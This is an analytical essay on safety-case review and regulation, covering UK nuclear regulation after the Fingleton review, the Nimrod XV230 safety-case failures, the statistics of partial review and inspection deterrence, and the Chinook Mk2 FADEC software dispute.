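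The NRC also considers the costs it imposes more formally. To require a change at an existing plant, it normally has to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. This test does not apply to changes needed for "adequate protection", which the NRC must secure regardless of cost. To calculate benefits and costs, the NRC assigns a dollar value to radiation exposure. In a 2015 draft, it multiplied a value of $9 million per life by a risk of 0.00057 per person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose, to get about $5,100 per person-rem.

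In Britain, Radov and colleagues found only one case in which an operator had given ONR a formal cost-benefit analysis, and it seemed to have had almost no influence. They found that ONR tended not to ask what its decisions would cost, and suggested that it find out more. They also noted that ONR has little financial incentive to find a quicker way to do a job once it has assigned inspectors to it, because it recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates.

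### The Fingleton review

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was a central cause. He also blamed indecisive government departments and companies with little financial reason to control costs. He called the industry's safety record excellent.

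According to Fingleton, nuclear safety cases have grown longer because operators add detail to avoid objections from the regulator, which is much the same reason offshore ones have grown. To cope, operators and regulators hire consultants, who profit from complexity and so have little reason to reduce it. The approvals for a project, including environmental and planning documents, often run to tens of thousands of pages. Fingleton thought that outsourcing also weakened regulators' direct scrutiny, most of all in defence. ONR insists on supervising its contractors closely, which is a reasonable answer, but supervision takes experienced people, who are scarce.

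The nuclear workforce was about 96,000 when Fingleton reported, and planned programmes would need about 120,000 by the early 2030s. Allowing for retirement and other departures, employers would have to recruit around 40,000 people in five years. Fingleton expected critical shortages of safety case experts, among others. He criticised pay at several regulators, naming the Environment Agency, Natural England and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which often offered too little to attract and keep good technical staff.

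Fingleton was more concerned that inexperienced reviewers would ask for too much than that they would let hazards through. A reviewer who lacks the experience to judge that a risk is small enough may ask for another study or another safety system, because nobody will blame them for caution. A lack of expertise can therefore make regulation more expensive as well as less effective.

One of Fingleton's examples is ONR's target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives to anyone outside it in normal operation. ONR starts from a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which it regards as broadly acceptable, and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to the risk of death:

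0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, so the target is less than a hundredth of that. To save effort, ONR's inspectors stop spending time on whether a dose should be lower once it is below the target. An operator may lawfully stop at a higher dose if reducing it further is not reasonably practicable. Fingleton objects that such low targets encourage people to eliminate risk rather than weigh it against cost.

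Fear of the regulator can raise an operator's costs even when the regulator has done nothing. One operator told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing methods, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like them. The regulator said that nobody had asked it. Fingleton did not name the companies in such stories or cite the supporting evidence, so that people could speak openly. This probably helped, but it also makes the stories hard to check.

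He recommended shorter safety cases that operators would actually use, better pay for regulators' technical staff, and much greater reliance on reviews by trusted foreign regulators. He also wanted ONR to change how it charges. It charges the same rate for every inspector, regardless of experience, and cannot build up reserves to invest in its own expertise. A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation would make the final decision on major questions now split between several bodies.

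### ONR's reply and the changes since

ONR had already responded to the taskforce's interim report in September. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) defended independent assessment on ONR's behalf but agreed that operators rarely challenge ONR's decisions. She said ONR was looking for ways to make them confident enough to do so. An independent study of its culture, which ONR commissioned in 2023, praised its professionalism and technical expertise but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

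Grant also aimed to decide on reactor designs within two years and on site licences within one. Fingleton adopted the same targets in his final report. Two years would be less than half the time the UK HPR1000 took. Grant attached conditions to the targets, including a mature design, good submissions and closer cooperation with the NRC.

Export licensing has delayed ONR's cooperation with other regulators. ONR needs a licence to share controlled information with them, and getting one for the NRC took more than two years. Work involving such information with the French regulator had been on hold since March 2025 because the regulator's head office had changed address and the licence needed amending. The government could remove these delays without making ONR's reviews any less thorough.

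By June 2026 ONR had announced new frameworks for assessing reactor designs, in *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*. The frameworks are meant to remove duplication and reduce the time and effort needed for approval, but it won't be clear whether they do until designs have gone through them. The proposed commission is further off because it needs an act of Parliament. Fingleton's target for it was the end of 2027.

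### What did the extra depth buy?

Much of the argument about value concerns Hinkley Point C. In January 2024 the EDF company building it announced that it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR tried to trace the changes but could not identify most of them. It counted 82 that it had agreed during the generic assessment. The company had classed only 7% of the later changes, made during detailed design, as significant, and some of those because of their cost rather than safety. ONR estimated that the building alterations it had influenced accounted for less than 5% of the concrete and steel.

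ONR was assessing its own record here, and the amount of concrete is a poor guide to cost. ONR acknowledged that an extra floor may need little concrete but a great deal of redesign.

The hardwired backup is a better test because its purpose and consequences are known. According to Fingleton, it needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each of the two reactors, control panels twice the size and more air conditioning, so the buildings needed extra floors. The design took over a decade, and the change added hundreds of millions of pounds to the project's cost.

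Fingleton points out that the French version of the reactor, at Flamanville, satisfied its regulator without a third system. ONR replies that the French regulator had raised the same objection, but Flamanville's design was further advanced, so its designers duplicated some safety functions between the two existing systems instead. Both accounts can be true, but neither shows whether the French solution would have been good enough at Hinkley or includes an estimate of how much the backup reduced the risk of an accident.

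It is possible to work out roughly how large the reduction would have to be. Suppose the backup cost £300 million and the two reactors run for 60 years each. Radov and colleagues cite a 2008 study which put the cost of a very severe accident at a reactor in south-west England at £15.5 billion, counting harm to people, waste disposal and lost production. If the backup lowers the yearly chance of such an accident at each reactor by p, the expected benefit is:

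120 × p × £15.5 billion

ONR's guidance suggests that a cost may be grossly disproportionate when it is between 2 and 10 times the benefit, depending on the risk, although inspectors almost never use these factors. At a factor of 10, EDF could refuse to fit the backup only if p were below about 1 in 62,000. At a factor of 2, the threshold would be about 1 in 12,000. Including the damage to public trust and to the nuclear industry elsewhere would lower both thresholds, perhaps by a lot, but Radov and colleagues thought that nobody could sensibly put a price on those losses.

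EDF never made an argument of this kind. ONR says the companies did not claim gross disproportion for the backup or any other modification, even as costs rose. Fingleton attributes this to operators' fear of delay and damage to their reputation, and to their weak incentives to save money. British law relies on the operator to object when a safety measure costs far too much. If operators don't object, and the regulator tends not to ask about cost, a deeper review will keep producing additions whose costs nobody has weighed against their benefits.

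The benefit of the regime as a whole is even harder to measure. Severe nuclear accidents are so rare that a country could weaken its regulation considerably without seeing more of them for decades. Radov and colleagues concluded that any monetary value placed on ONR's work would depend on arbitrary guesses about what the industry would have done under a different regulator.

Later designs provide some indirect evidence. EDF and AREVA originally planned to insulate the EPR's main components with fibrous material. ONR was concerned that a burst pipe could tear fibres loose, and that these would clog the emergency cooling system's filters or reach the fuel and cause it to overheat. The Hinkley company eventually replaced nearly all of the fibre with metal insulation and other alternatives, and the EPR2, the successor planned for France, also keeps fibre to a minimum. ONR has no authority over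 French reactors, so the designer's decision is better evidence that the change was worthwhile than ONR's opinion. But Britain's Sizewell B already had metal insulation, and other reactor designers had also moved away from fibre, so the EPR2 might have used little fibre even without ONR's review.

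## Why did nobody catch the errors in the Nimrod safety case?

Nuclear inspectors read only part of a safety case, but the independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, the RAF's maritime reconnaissance aircraft, signed it off without reading any of the reports. Britain's Ministry of Defence had commissioned the safety case, and its own project team did not read the reports carefully. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft, and the project team had rated it "Tolerable".

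Most of what the public knows about this comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister whom the Defence Secretary appointed in December 2007 to look into the wider causes. Pennington noted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, for the London Review of Books, that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's premises and borrowed some of his staff from it, but thought his conclusions left no doubt about his independence. That seems right, since five of the ten people Haddon-Cave criticised by name came from the ministry, including two very senior officers.

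### A hot pipe near the fuel

The Nimrod was developed from the Comet airliner and entered service in 1969. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* attributes the loss to design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three different times. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried hot air through a bay beside a fuel tank. In about 1979 British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems, added an air-conditioning pack with more hot ducting in the same bay. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, which gave fuel a new way to reach the ducts.

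Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot ducting ignited the fire. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it might have leaked from a coupling in the bay. Haddon-Cave (2013) said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore industry, that the ducts reached about 400°C. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode.

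The danger of fuel touching a pipe at 400°C was easy to understand, but it came from a combination of changes made over 20 years, so an engineer who looked at only one of them could miss it. A safety case was supposed to make someone look at all of them together. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

### Who had to check what

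Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod's was already under way by then. It took from 2001 to 2005 and involved three organisations:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It had to identify the hazards, assess them and give evidence that suitable measures controlled them.
- The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry's office for supporting the aircraft in service, was BAE's customer. It had to manage and check BAE's work, and then carry out the third phase, in which it decided what to do about the remaining risks.
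- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It had to check that BAE had categorised the risks properly and supplied the evidence, and to tell the ministry if it had not.

This differs from the offshore arrangement, in which the operator writes the case and a regulator can refuse it. The RAF operated the Nimrod, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped write the case. Very few people there even knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. Lord Cullen had wanted operators to do the thinking for themselves, but the manufacturer did it instead of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

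The ministry also had no independent aviation regulator at the time. The project team therefore had to represent the operator and act as the main reviewer, while meeting savings targets.

### The handover

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning it had not shown that the risk was under control, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were both, so BAE had left at least 40% but less than 70% unfinished. For many of the unfinished hazards, it had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

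BAE left Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducting, open and unclassified. It had therefore listed the fatal hazard without properly assessing it.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave QinetiQ and the project team the misleading impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the job, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ had not properly briefed the person it sent to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ and the project team then signed off BAE's work. Haddon-Cave later described the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

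BAE's concealment explains why people left the meetings reassured, but not why they stayed that way once they had the reports. Suppose a reader had opened five hazard entries at random. With 40% of them open, the chance of finding at least one open entry would have been:

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

A reader who checked ten entries would probably not have found H73, but would almost certainly have learned that the safety case was unfinished, which was reason enough to send it back. Even an offshore assessor's usual sample of three topics would have had a fair chance of showing this.

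### How the fire hazard became "tolerable"

The project team then had to "sentence" each hazard that BAE had left unresolved, which meant deciding how serious the risk was and whether the ministry could accept it.

According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Wing Commander Michael Eagles should have been in charge of the safety case, but he delegated it "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager. Walsh lacked the experience or competence to manage it, and Haddon-Cave thought he should not have been put in that position with so little supervision. Walsh assessed hazards himself, in a way Haddon-Cave called "slapdash". When he realised he had overlooked important matters, he hid his mistakes instead of telling his superiors.

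The team rated H73 "Tolerable" during this third phase without doing the missing analysis. Haddon-Cave considered the basis for the team's decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". If the team had left the entry open, the next reader could have seen that there was still work to do.

The team had two other chances to catch the error. The first was to follow its own safety management plan and properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, but it did neither. The second came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was not finished until the following year, so the team still had time to look at H73 again.

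Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, later told the inquest that they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known at the time what they knew by the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Lack of knowledge only partly explains the failure. The team did not know that XV230 would burn, but it could have known that BAE had not properly assessed the fire hazard.

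### Would more reviewers have helped?

Lack of knowledge was part of the reason nobody caught the errors. Walsh was inexperienced and QinetiQ's representative was badly briefed. The ministry had not tracked trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures, so even a conscientious reviewer would have lacked some useful evidence. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm either, because people had got used to them.

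A maintenance engineer from Kinloss might have filled these gaps, though more reviewers from the same offices would not have. The people who maintained the aircraft knew best how it behaved after 30 years of use.

The project team was also short of time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on organisational causes, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. In 2002 the ministry began a programme to reduce manpower by 20–40%. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the fleet, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft flying. A witness called Baber's job "awesome", and Baber told Haddon-Cave he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him who had shared responsibility for airworthiness.

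Extra staff would have helped, because a second experienced engineer in the project team could have read BAE's reports while Baber and Eagles dealt with everything else. But the work lasted about four years, far longer than it takes to read a set of reports, so a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain why the team didn't read them. QinetiQ's staff didn't read them either, even though QinetiQ did not have to deliver the ministry's savings.

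Lack of time is therefore a weaker explanation than the low priority that both organisations gave to the task.

Financial pressure affected both BAE and the ministry. BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, Chris Lowe, hoped the project would open up new business for the company. In Haddon-Cave's view, Lowe's priority was to deliver an impressive-looking set of reports on time. A former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, whereas previously you had to be on top of airworthiness.

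Hiring more reviewers might have made concealment riskier for BAE, but only if they read the reports and had the authority to hold up the work. BAE would still have had just as much to gain from finishing on time.

Nobody caught the errors mainly because people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But a good record is weak evidence about rare events. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fire on each flight, the chance of completing 10,000 flights without a fire is about 37%.

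The record also included years when conditions were different. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. The early years therefore provided little evidence about the risk of fuel overflowing during refuelling in 2006.

Extra reviewers who shared this assumption would probably have made the same mistake. The problem resembles the shared software bug in the reactor control systems. An extra signature can even do harm, because it gives the next person another reason not to check.

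*DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems to be easier to certify, offers a different explanation. It argues that no evaluator would have the resources to find all the flaws in a case that covered every source of failure in full, and that the Nimrod case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition apart. The general point is reasonable, but it excuses the Nimrod's reviewers too easily, because they only had to notice that BAE had left at least two-fifths of the hazards unresolved.

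More reviewers would therefore have eased the shortage of time, and reviewers with the right expertise would have supplied some of the missing knowledge. But they would not have removed the commercial pressure or the assumption that the Nimrod was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to be an "intelligent customer", also called an informed customer, which pays others to do technical work but keeps enough expertise to specify the work, question it and recognise when it is poor. In his 2013 speech, he warned against outsourcing one's thinking along with the work, and recommended questions such as "Can you show me?" Asking that question at the Nimrod handover would have revealed the open hazards.

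### The companies' replies and the start of the decline

BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it wanted time to study the report and would try to learn from it.

BAE had reason to question the physical evidence. Enemy activity cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's board of inquiry could identify only the most probable causes, although British civil accident investigators and the US Air Force's safety centre confirmed its main conclusions. But uncertainty about the source of the fuel has no bearing on whether BAE finished the safety case. Leaving hazards open and unclassified would have been a serious failure even if XV230 had landed safely.

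The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, accepted the findings, The Independent reported, and he apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF.

Haddon-Cave traced the ministry's organisational failures to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, but some of his evidence suggests that the decline began earlier. If so, the officers in charge after 1998 inherited part of the problem.

In July 1998 an RAF team reported low manning, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force, and said that surveys over the previous two years had found the same. The Strategic Defence Review came out only that year, so it cannot have caused the shortages those surveys found.

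Good evidence also shows that things got worse after 1998. Officials dismissed that year's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry later abolished the post of RAF Chief Engineer and gave up full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had carried out the 1998 review, also disappeared. These cuts matter just as much if the decline began earlier, but the date affects the remedy, because returning to the arrangements of 1998 would have brought back a system already short of experienced people.

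### What the ministry changed

Haddon-Cave counted 84 recommendations and said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of them. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, puts the total at 90. The recommendations included reappointing an RAF Chief Engineer, naming the people in front-line commands who were responsible for safety, and requiring people to report safety problems.

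The largest change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The ministry set it up in April 2010, and it issued its rules in August 2011. Haddon-Cave had wanted regulation to be independent of the people who operate or buy the aircraft. In 2013 he said the authority was well on the way to being a world-class organisation, but it was only three years old and he was judging a reform he had proposed.

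He also recommended renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", so that the people writing it would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He wanted the services or the regulator to write it in-house, with a major role for front-line crews, and to keep it short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk.

This would make the operator do the thinking again, as Cullen intended offshore. But Haddon-Cave also recommended that the regulator own each aircraft's risk case. That is hard to reconcile with his demand for independence, because a regulator may find it harder to refuse a case it owns.

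In 2017 Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, but said they were open to abuse and could become a "comfort blanket". He added that Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, including that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The RAF's Sentry radar aircraft are a small test of the reforms. In 2016 the RAF grounded all six after a routine inspection found serious problems with electrical wiring and cabin conditioning. Later press reports said that wiring under the floor had been arcing, which could have started a fire. Finding the problems and stopping the flights was an improvement on the handling of the Nimrod, but these were again old aircraft with an unresolved fire risk. Aerossurance reported that a 2017 seminar on ageing military aircraft discussed poor wiring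 maintenance and the continued use on the Sentry of a flammable insulation material, 18 years after a fatal airliner fire had shown the danger. Aerossurance questioned how much progress the ministry had made since 2006, but credited a new team with positive action.

An informed customer also needs staff who can understand what suppliers give them. In 2009, Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod team for outsourcing its thinking. Fingleton's criticisms of pay at the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and of outsourcing in defence suggest that such staff were still scarce in 2025.

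## How likely is a partial review to find a serious flaw?

BAE left at least two-fifths of the Nimrod's hazards open, so a reader who looked at a handful of entries would almost certainly have noticed some of them. But if a more careful operator makes one serious mistake in an otherwise sound case, a reviewer who reads only part of the case will probably miss it.

### The odds of reading the right topic

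Suppose a safety case covers N topics, f of them contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer picks n at random to read closely. C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n topics out of N, and C(N − f, n) is the number of ways to pick only sound ones. The chance that the sample includes at least one flawed topic is:

1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

The hypothetical platform has 12 major accident events, and NOPSEMA wants its assessors to study at least two such events in detail where possible. There are 66 ways to pick two events from 12. If only the compressor fire is flawed, 11 of those pairs include it, so the chance of studying it is one in six. If three events are flawed, 30 of the pairs include at least one of them, and the chance rises to 45%.

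| Events read, out of 12 | 1 flawed | 3 flawed | 6 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 77% |
| 3 | 25% | 62% | 91% |
| 6 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

Nuclear safeguards inspectors, who check that a state has not diverted material to weapons, start from the other end. They decide what chance of missing a diversion they can tolerate, call it β, and work out how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/f))

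Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and a bomb takes 8 kg. A thief who empties whole containers must empty at least eight, so f is 8. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors must check about 50.

The inspectors need to check only a quarter of the containers because a thief needs several of them, but a safety case can fail because of one bad assumption about one valve. When only one item is flawed (f = 1), the same formula requires checking 180 of 200 containers, or 11 of 12 accident events.

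### How often do reviewers notice a flaw?

A reviewer who reads the flawed topic still has to see what is wrong with it. If that happens half the time, the chance of catching the compressor flaw falls from one in six to one in twelve, or about 8%. (Assessors also read the other ten events lightly, which should add a little.)

There is little evidence on the real figure. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two people independently read three real safety cases and marked any faulty reasoning. One was for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, another was for a nuclear waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary argument for managing all of Europe's airspace as one system.

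In the aircraft separation case, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but they had only four in common. The overlap was small partly because the argument repeated one bad inference many times, and the first reviewer stopped marking it after a few instances. But agreement is even lower if that inference is counted once, because the reviewers then found 15 different flaws between them and both found only that one.

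The two reviewers agreed more on the airspace case, whose argument took up two pages of diagrams. One marked ten fallacies, the other marked eight, and four were the same. The first reviewer found four of the second's eight, which suggests a success rate of about 50%, and the second found four of the first's ten, which suggests 40%. If those rates are right, the argument contained about 20 fallacies and the reviewers together missed about six.

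These rates could be too high, because two readers tend to find the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones. They could also be too low for a professional regulator. Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that non-experts could follow, and the reviewers judged only the form of the argument. An experienced engineer would also know how such systems fail. But an engineer who knows why a conclusion is true may not notice that the reason is missing from the case.

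Reviewers can also object to sound reasoning. In the waste store case, one reviewer found nothing wrong. The other marked three passages as flawed, but both later agreed that the reasoning in one of them was valid.

A checklist might help reviewers find flaws. Greenwell and colleagues produced one with 33 fallacies in eight groups, and planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for bad arguments with and without it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies the doubts that can undermine a case. Neither list is evidence that reviewers who use it find more flaws.

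A regulator can also add a second reader, though this is expensive. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review these arguments by hand, which takes costly expertise. If two readers each independently spot half the flaws, together they spot 75%. Having both read the same two accident events raises the chance of catching the compressor flaw from 8% to 12.5%, while giving the second reader two different events raises it to about 17%. So a regulator that can afford another reader should usually have that person read a different part of the case, unless a few topics matter much more than the rest or need more than one kind of specialist.

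### Choosing topics on purpose

NOPSEMA and ONR both concentrate on the greatest risks. If flaws tend to be in the same places, their partial reviews are much more likely to find one than reviews of randomly chosen topics would be.

Suppose the flawed event is three times as likely to be picked as any other event at each draw. On the first draw it has 3 chances in 14. If the assessor picks something else, it has 3 chances in 13 on the second. The chance of picking it at all is:

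1 − (11/14 × 10/13) ≈ 40%

But operators know roughly what assessors look for, so their engineers will naturally spend longest on the chapters they expect someone to read, which may leave the flaw in one of the others. If the flawed event is only a third as likely to be picked as any other, the chance falls to:

1 − (33/34 × 30/31) ≈ 6%

The same two hours of an assessor's time could therefore be more than six times as useful in one situation as in the other. When operators polish certain chapters, there is some benefit, because some of the polishing will be real engineering. For example, an operator that expects questions about the pipeline valve may test it.

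*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory of this problem, which began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing and environmental surveillance. The theory extends ordinary statistical testing to cases where the person being inspected may be trying to evade detection. If an operator knows the assessor will always read the two riskiest of twelve events, it can neglect the other ten without being caught. If the assessor picks two at random, each event has a one in six chance of being read, so the operator risks being caught whichever event it neglects.

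Random choice makes no use of the assessor's judgement, though. A reasonable compromise is to choose one event for its risk and draw the other at random from the remaining 11. Each of those 11 then has a 9% chance of a close reading, which is low but no longer zero.

### What a clean sample proves

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safety cases, 900 are sound and 100 have a flaw in one of their 12 accident events. An assessor reads two randomly chosen events from each case and finds every flaw in them. The assessor catches about 17 of the flawed cases. The other 983 or so pass, including about 83 that are flawed.

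Before the review, any given case had a 90% chance of being sound. For a case that passes, the chance rises to 900/983, or about 91.5%. If assessors notice only half the flaws they read, it rises to just 90.8%. Passing the review should therefore do little to reduce anyone's doubts about the platform.

A clean sample is stronger evidence that a case is sound when unsound cases usually contain several serious flaws rather than one. If each of the 100 unsound cases had six flawed events instead of one, a clean sample would raise the chance that a case was sound to 97.5%.

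### When a small sample is enough

Flaws probably often come in groups, because an operator with poor engineers, or managers who care only about the deadline, will make mistakes throughout the safety case.

Suppose four-fifths of operators are careful and get 2% of topics wrong, and the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. An assessor reads two topics from one operator's safety case. The chance that at least one is flawed is 4% if the operator is careful and 51% if the operator is careless. So when the assessor finds a flaw, the operator is careless about three times out of four. If the case has ten more topics, the assessor should then expect two or three of them to be flawed as well. If neither of the first two topics is flawed, the expected number of flawed topics among the other ten is about 0.5.

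ONR is therefore right to expect operators to fix the process as well as the document. A reviewer who finds one flaw and only asks the operator to correct it ignores most of what the sample revealed. This reasoning doesn't help when a careful operator has made one bad mistake, which can be just as deadly.

Sampling can also improve the parts of a safety case that the regulator doesn't read, because operators don't want to be caught. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001), inspection deters when someone can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

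Suppose an operator saves G by skipping a study, and loses L if the reviewer notices and refuses the case. If p is the chance that the reviewer notices, skipping the study doesn't pay when:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If p is one in six, L has to be more than five times G. If p is one in twelve, L has to be more than 11 times G, so a refusal has to cost the operator over £11 million if the study would cost £1 million. That is quite possible for a new platform, since a few months' delay could cost that much, but it is less likely for a revision, because the platform can keep running under its old case.

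A regulator can therefore make up for reading very little by being willing to refuse approval. If it usually lets operators patch a flaw during the assessment, L is only the cost of the patch, and even a thorough reviewer may not deter anyone. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, nobody was reading BAE's reports, so p was close to zero and no realistic penalty would have made much difference.

Timing matters too. Canty and colleagues studied violations that inspectors must detect within a critical time. An inspection that finds the sticking valve two years after start-up is useful only if there hasn't already been a fire.

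Deterrence works only on people who know they are cutting corners, so it won't prevent errors by an engineer who mistakenly believes that a valve shuts within a minute.

### The Chinook software

In 1993 a contractor examined part of the software that controlled the engines of a British military helicopter and found hundreds of faults. People were still arguing years later about what the faults meant.

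The Ministry of Defence was upgrading 32 Chinook helicopters to the new Mk2 standard. The engines had a new digital control system, FADEC, which used a computer to regulate the fuel. Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft testing centre, wanted to check the software by static code analysis, studying the code without running it. According to the National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), the contractor, EDS-Scicon, stopped after analysing 18% of the lines.

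Computer Weekly's *EDS report on 'dangerous' Chinook software published for the first time* gives the full results:

| EDS's category | In the code | In tracing the code to its documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very probably a real error, or a mismatch between code and documentation | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| 2. Poor code or documentation, but it probably works as intended | 154 | 39 | 193 |
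| 3. Obvious documentation slips, such as typing errors | 57 | 75 | 132 |
| 4. Matters of style | 101 | 3 | 104 |
| Total | 333 | 152 | 485 |

The National Audit Office reported only 21 category 1 and 154 category 2 anomalies, which match the figures for the code alone. EDS thought well-developed software should have few or no category 1 anomalies.

EDS found 21 category 1 anomalies in 17.8% of the lines. At the same rate per line, the whole program would contain about 118. But the sample wasn't typical. EDS had examined 102 modules, or 45% of the total, and the remaining modules were on average nearly four times as long. Scaling up by modules instead of lines gives about 46. Both estimates gave a reader reason to expect more errors in the unread code.

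The company responsible for the design reviewed all the anomalies EDS had found. It agreed that they were undesirable but said that none affected airworthiness. This is plausible, because EDS itself had put nearly half of the anomalies in categories it did not expect to cause software malfunctions, and even a real mismatch between code and documentation may be harmless in flight.

Boscombe Down, however, told the ministry in October 1993 that it could not recommend releasing the aircraft because of the "unquantifiable risk" from software it could not verify, and that a rewrite was essential. It objected to the whole program, including the four-fifths that EDS had not read, so clearing the known anomalies one by one did not resolve its objection.

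EDS had warned that when there are hundreds of anomalies, "the threshold of what is acceptable tends to be diminished", according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty*. In well-written code, a single category 1 anomaly would have worried people. EDS was also dissatisfied with some of the supplier's answers, because they always implied that nothing needed changing.

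The ministry rejected the method as well. It ended EDS's contract, saying that static code analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy and that defence standards did not support it. Computer Weekly's *MoD did not tell the whole truth on Chinook software* disputed this. The magazine had a 1991 version of a defence standard that specified static analysis for safety-critical software. Martyn Thomas, a software specialist, also wrote to the magazine to say that one of the ministry's own research establishments had developed the technique. The ministry also told MPs that FADEC had been through 70,000 hours of testing, but the total covered several versions, mainly one used by the US Army.

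Computer Weekly seems to have had the stronger argument about the method. The dispute would have been much easier to settle if, before EDS started, the ministry and Boscombe Down had agreed on how to test the software and how many errors would be too many.

In November 1993 the ministry released the Mk2 with restrictions that Boscombe Down had suggested in case the aircraft had to fly before its software was rewritten. One limited its weight to 18 tonnes, a weight at which it could normally fly on one engine. This was sensible because it reduced the danger from an engine failure whether or not anyone could find the fault in the software.

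On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The crash can't settle the argument about the software. Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011), in *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, agreed with the original RAF investigators that the evidence did not allow a definite finding about the cause. The engineering inspector found no sign that an engine malfunction had contributed, but could not confirm that the aircraft had been fully serviceable.

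The service record is ambiguous too. In June 1999 a defence minister told the Commons that FADEC malfunctions had caused no accidents since the Chinook entered service (Hansard, 1999). Computer Weekly reported that in the months before the crash an engine had twice cut out when FADEC went into backup mode, and that in a third incident the engines had surged during ground checks and damaged the helicopter. FADEC had not diagnosed a fault in any of the three incidents.

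Two parliamentary committees also drew different conclusions. In 1998 the Defence Committee thought the fleet was operating reasonably safely and that the software's lack of final approval did not raise safety-critical questions. That September the ministry lifted the remaining weight restriction after the manufacturer had fixed some of the anomalies and put the new version through a different kind of analysis.

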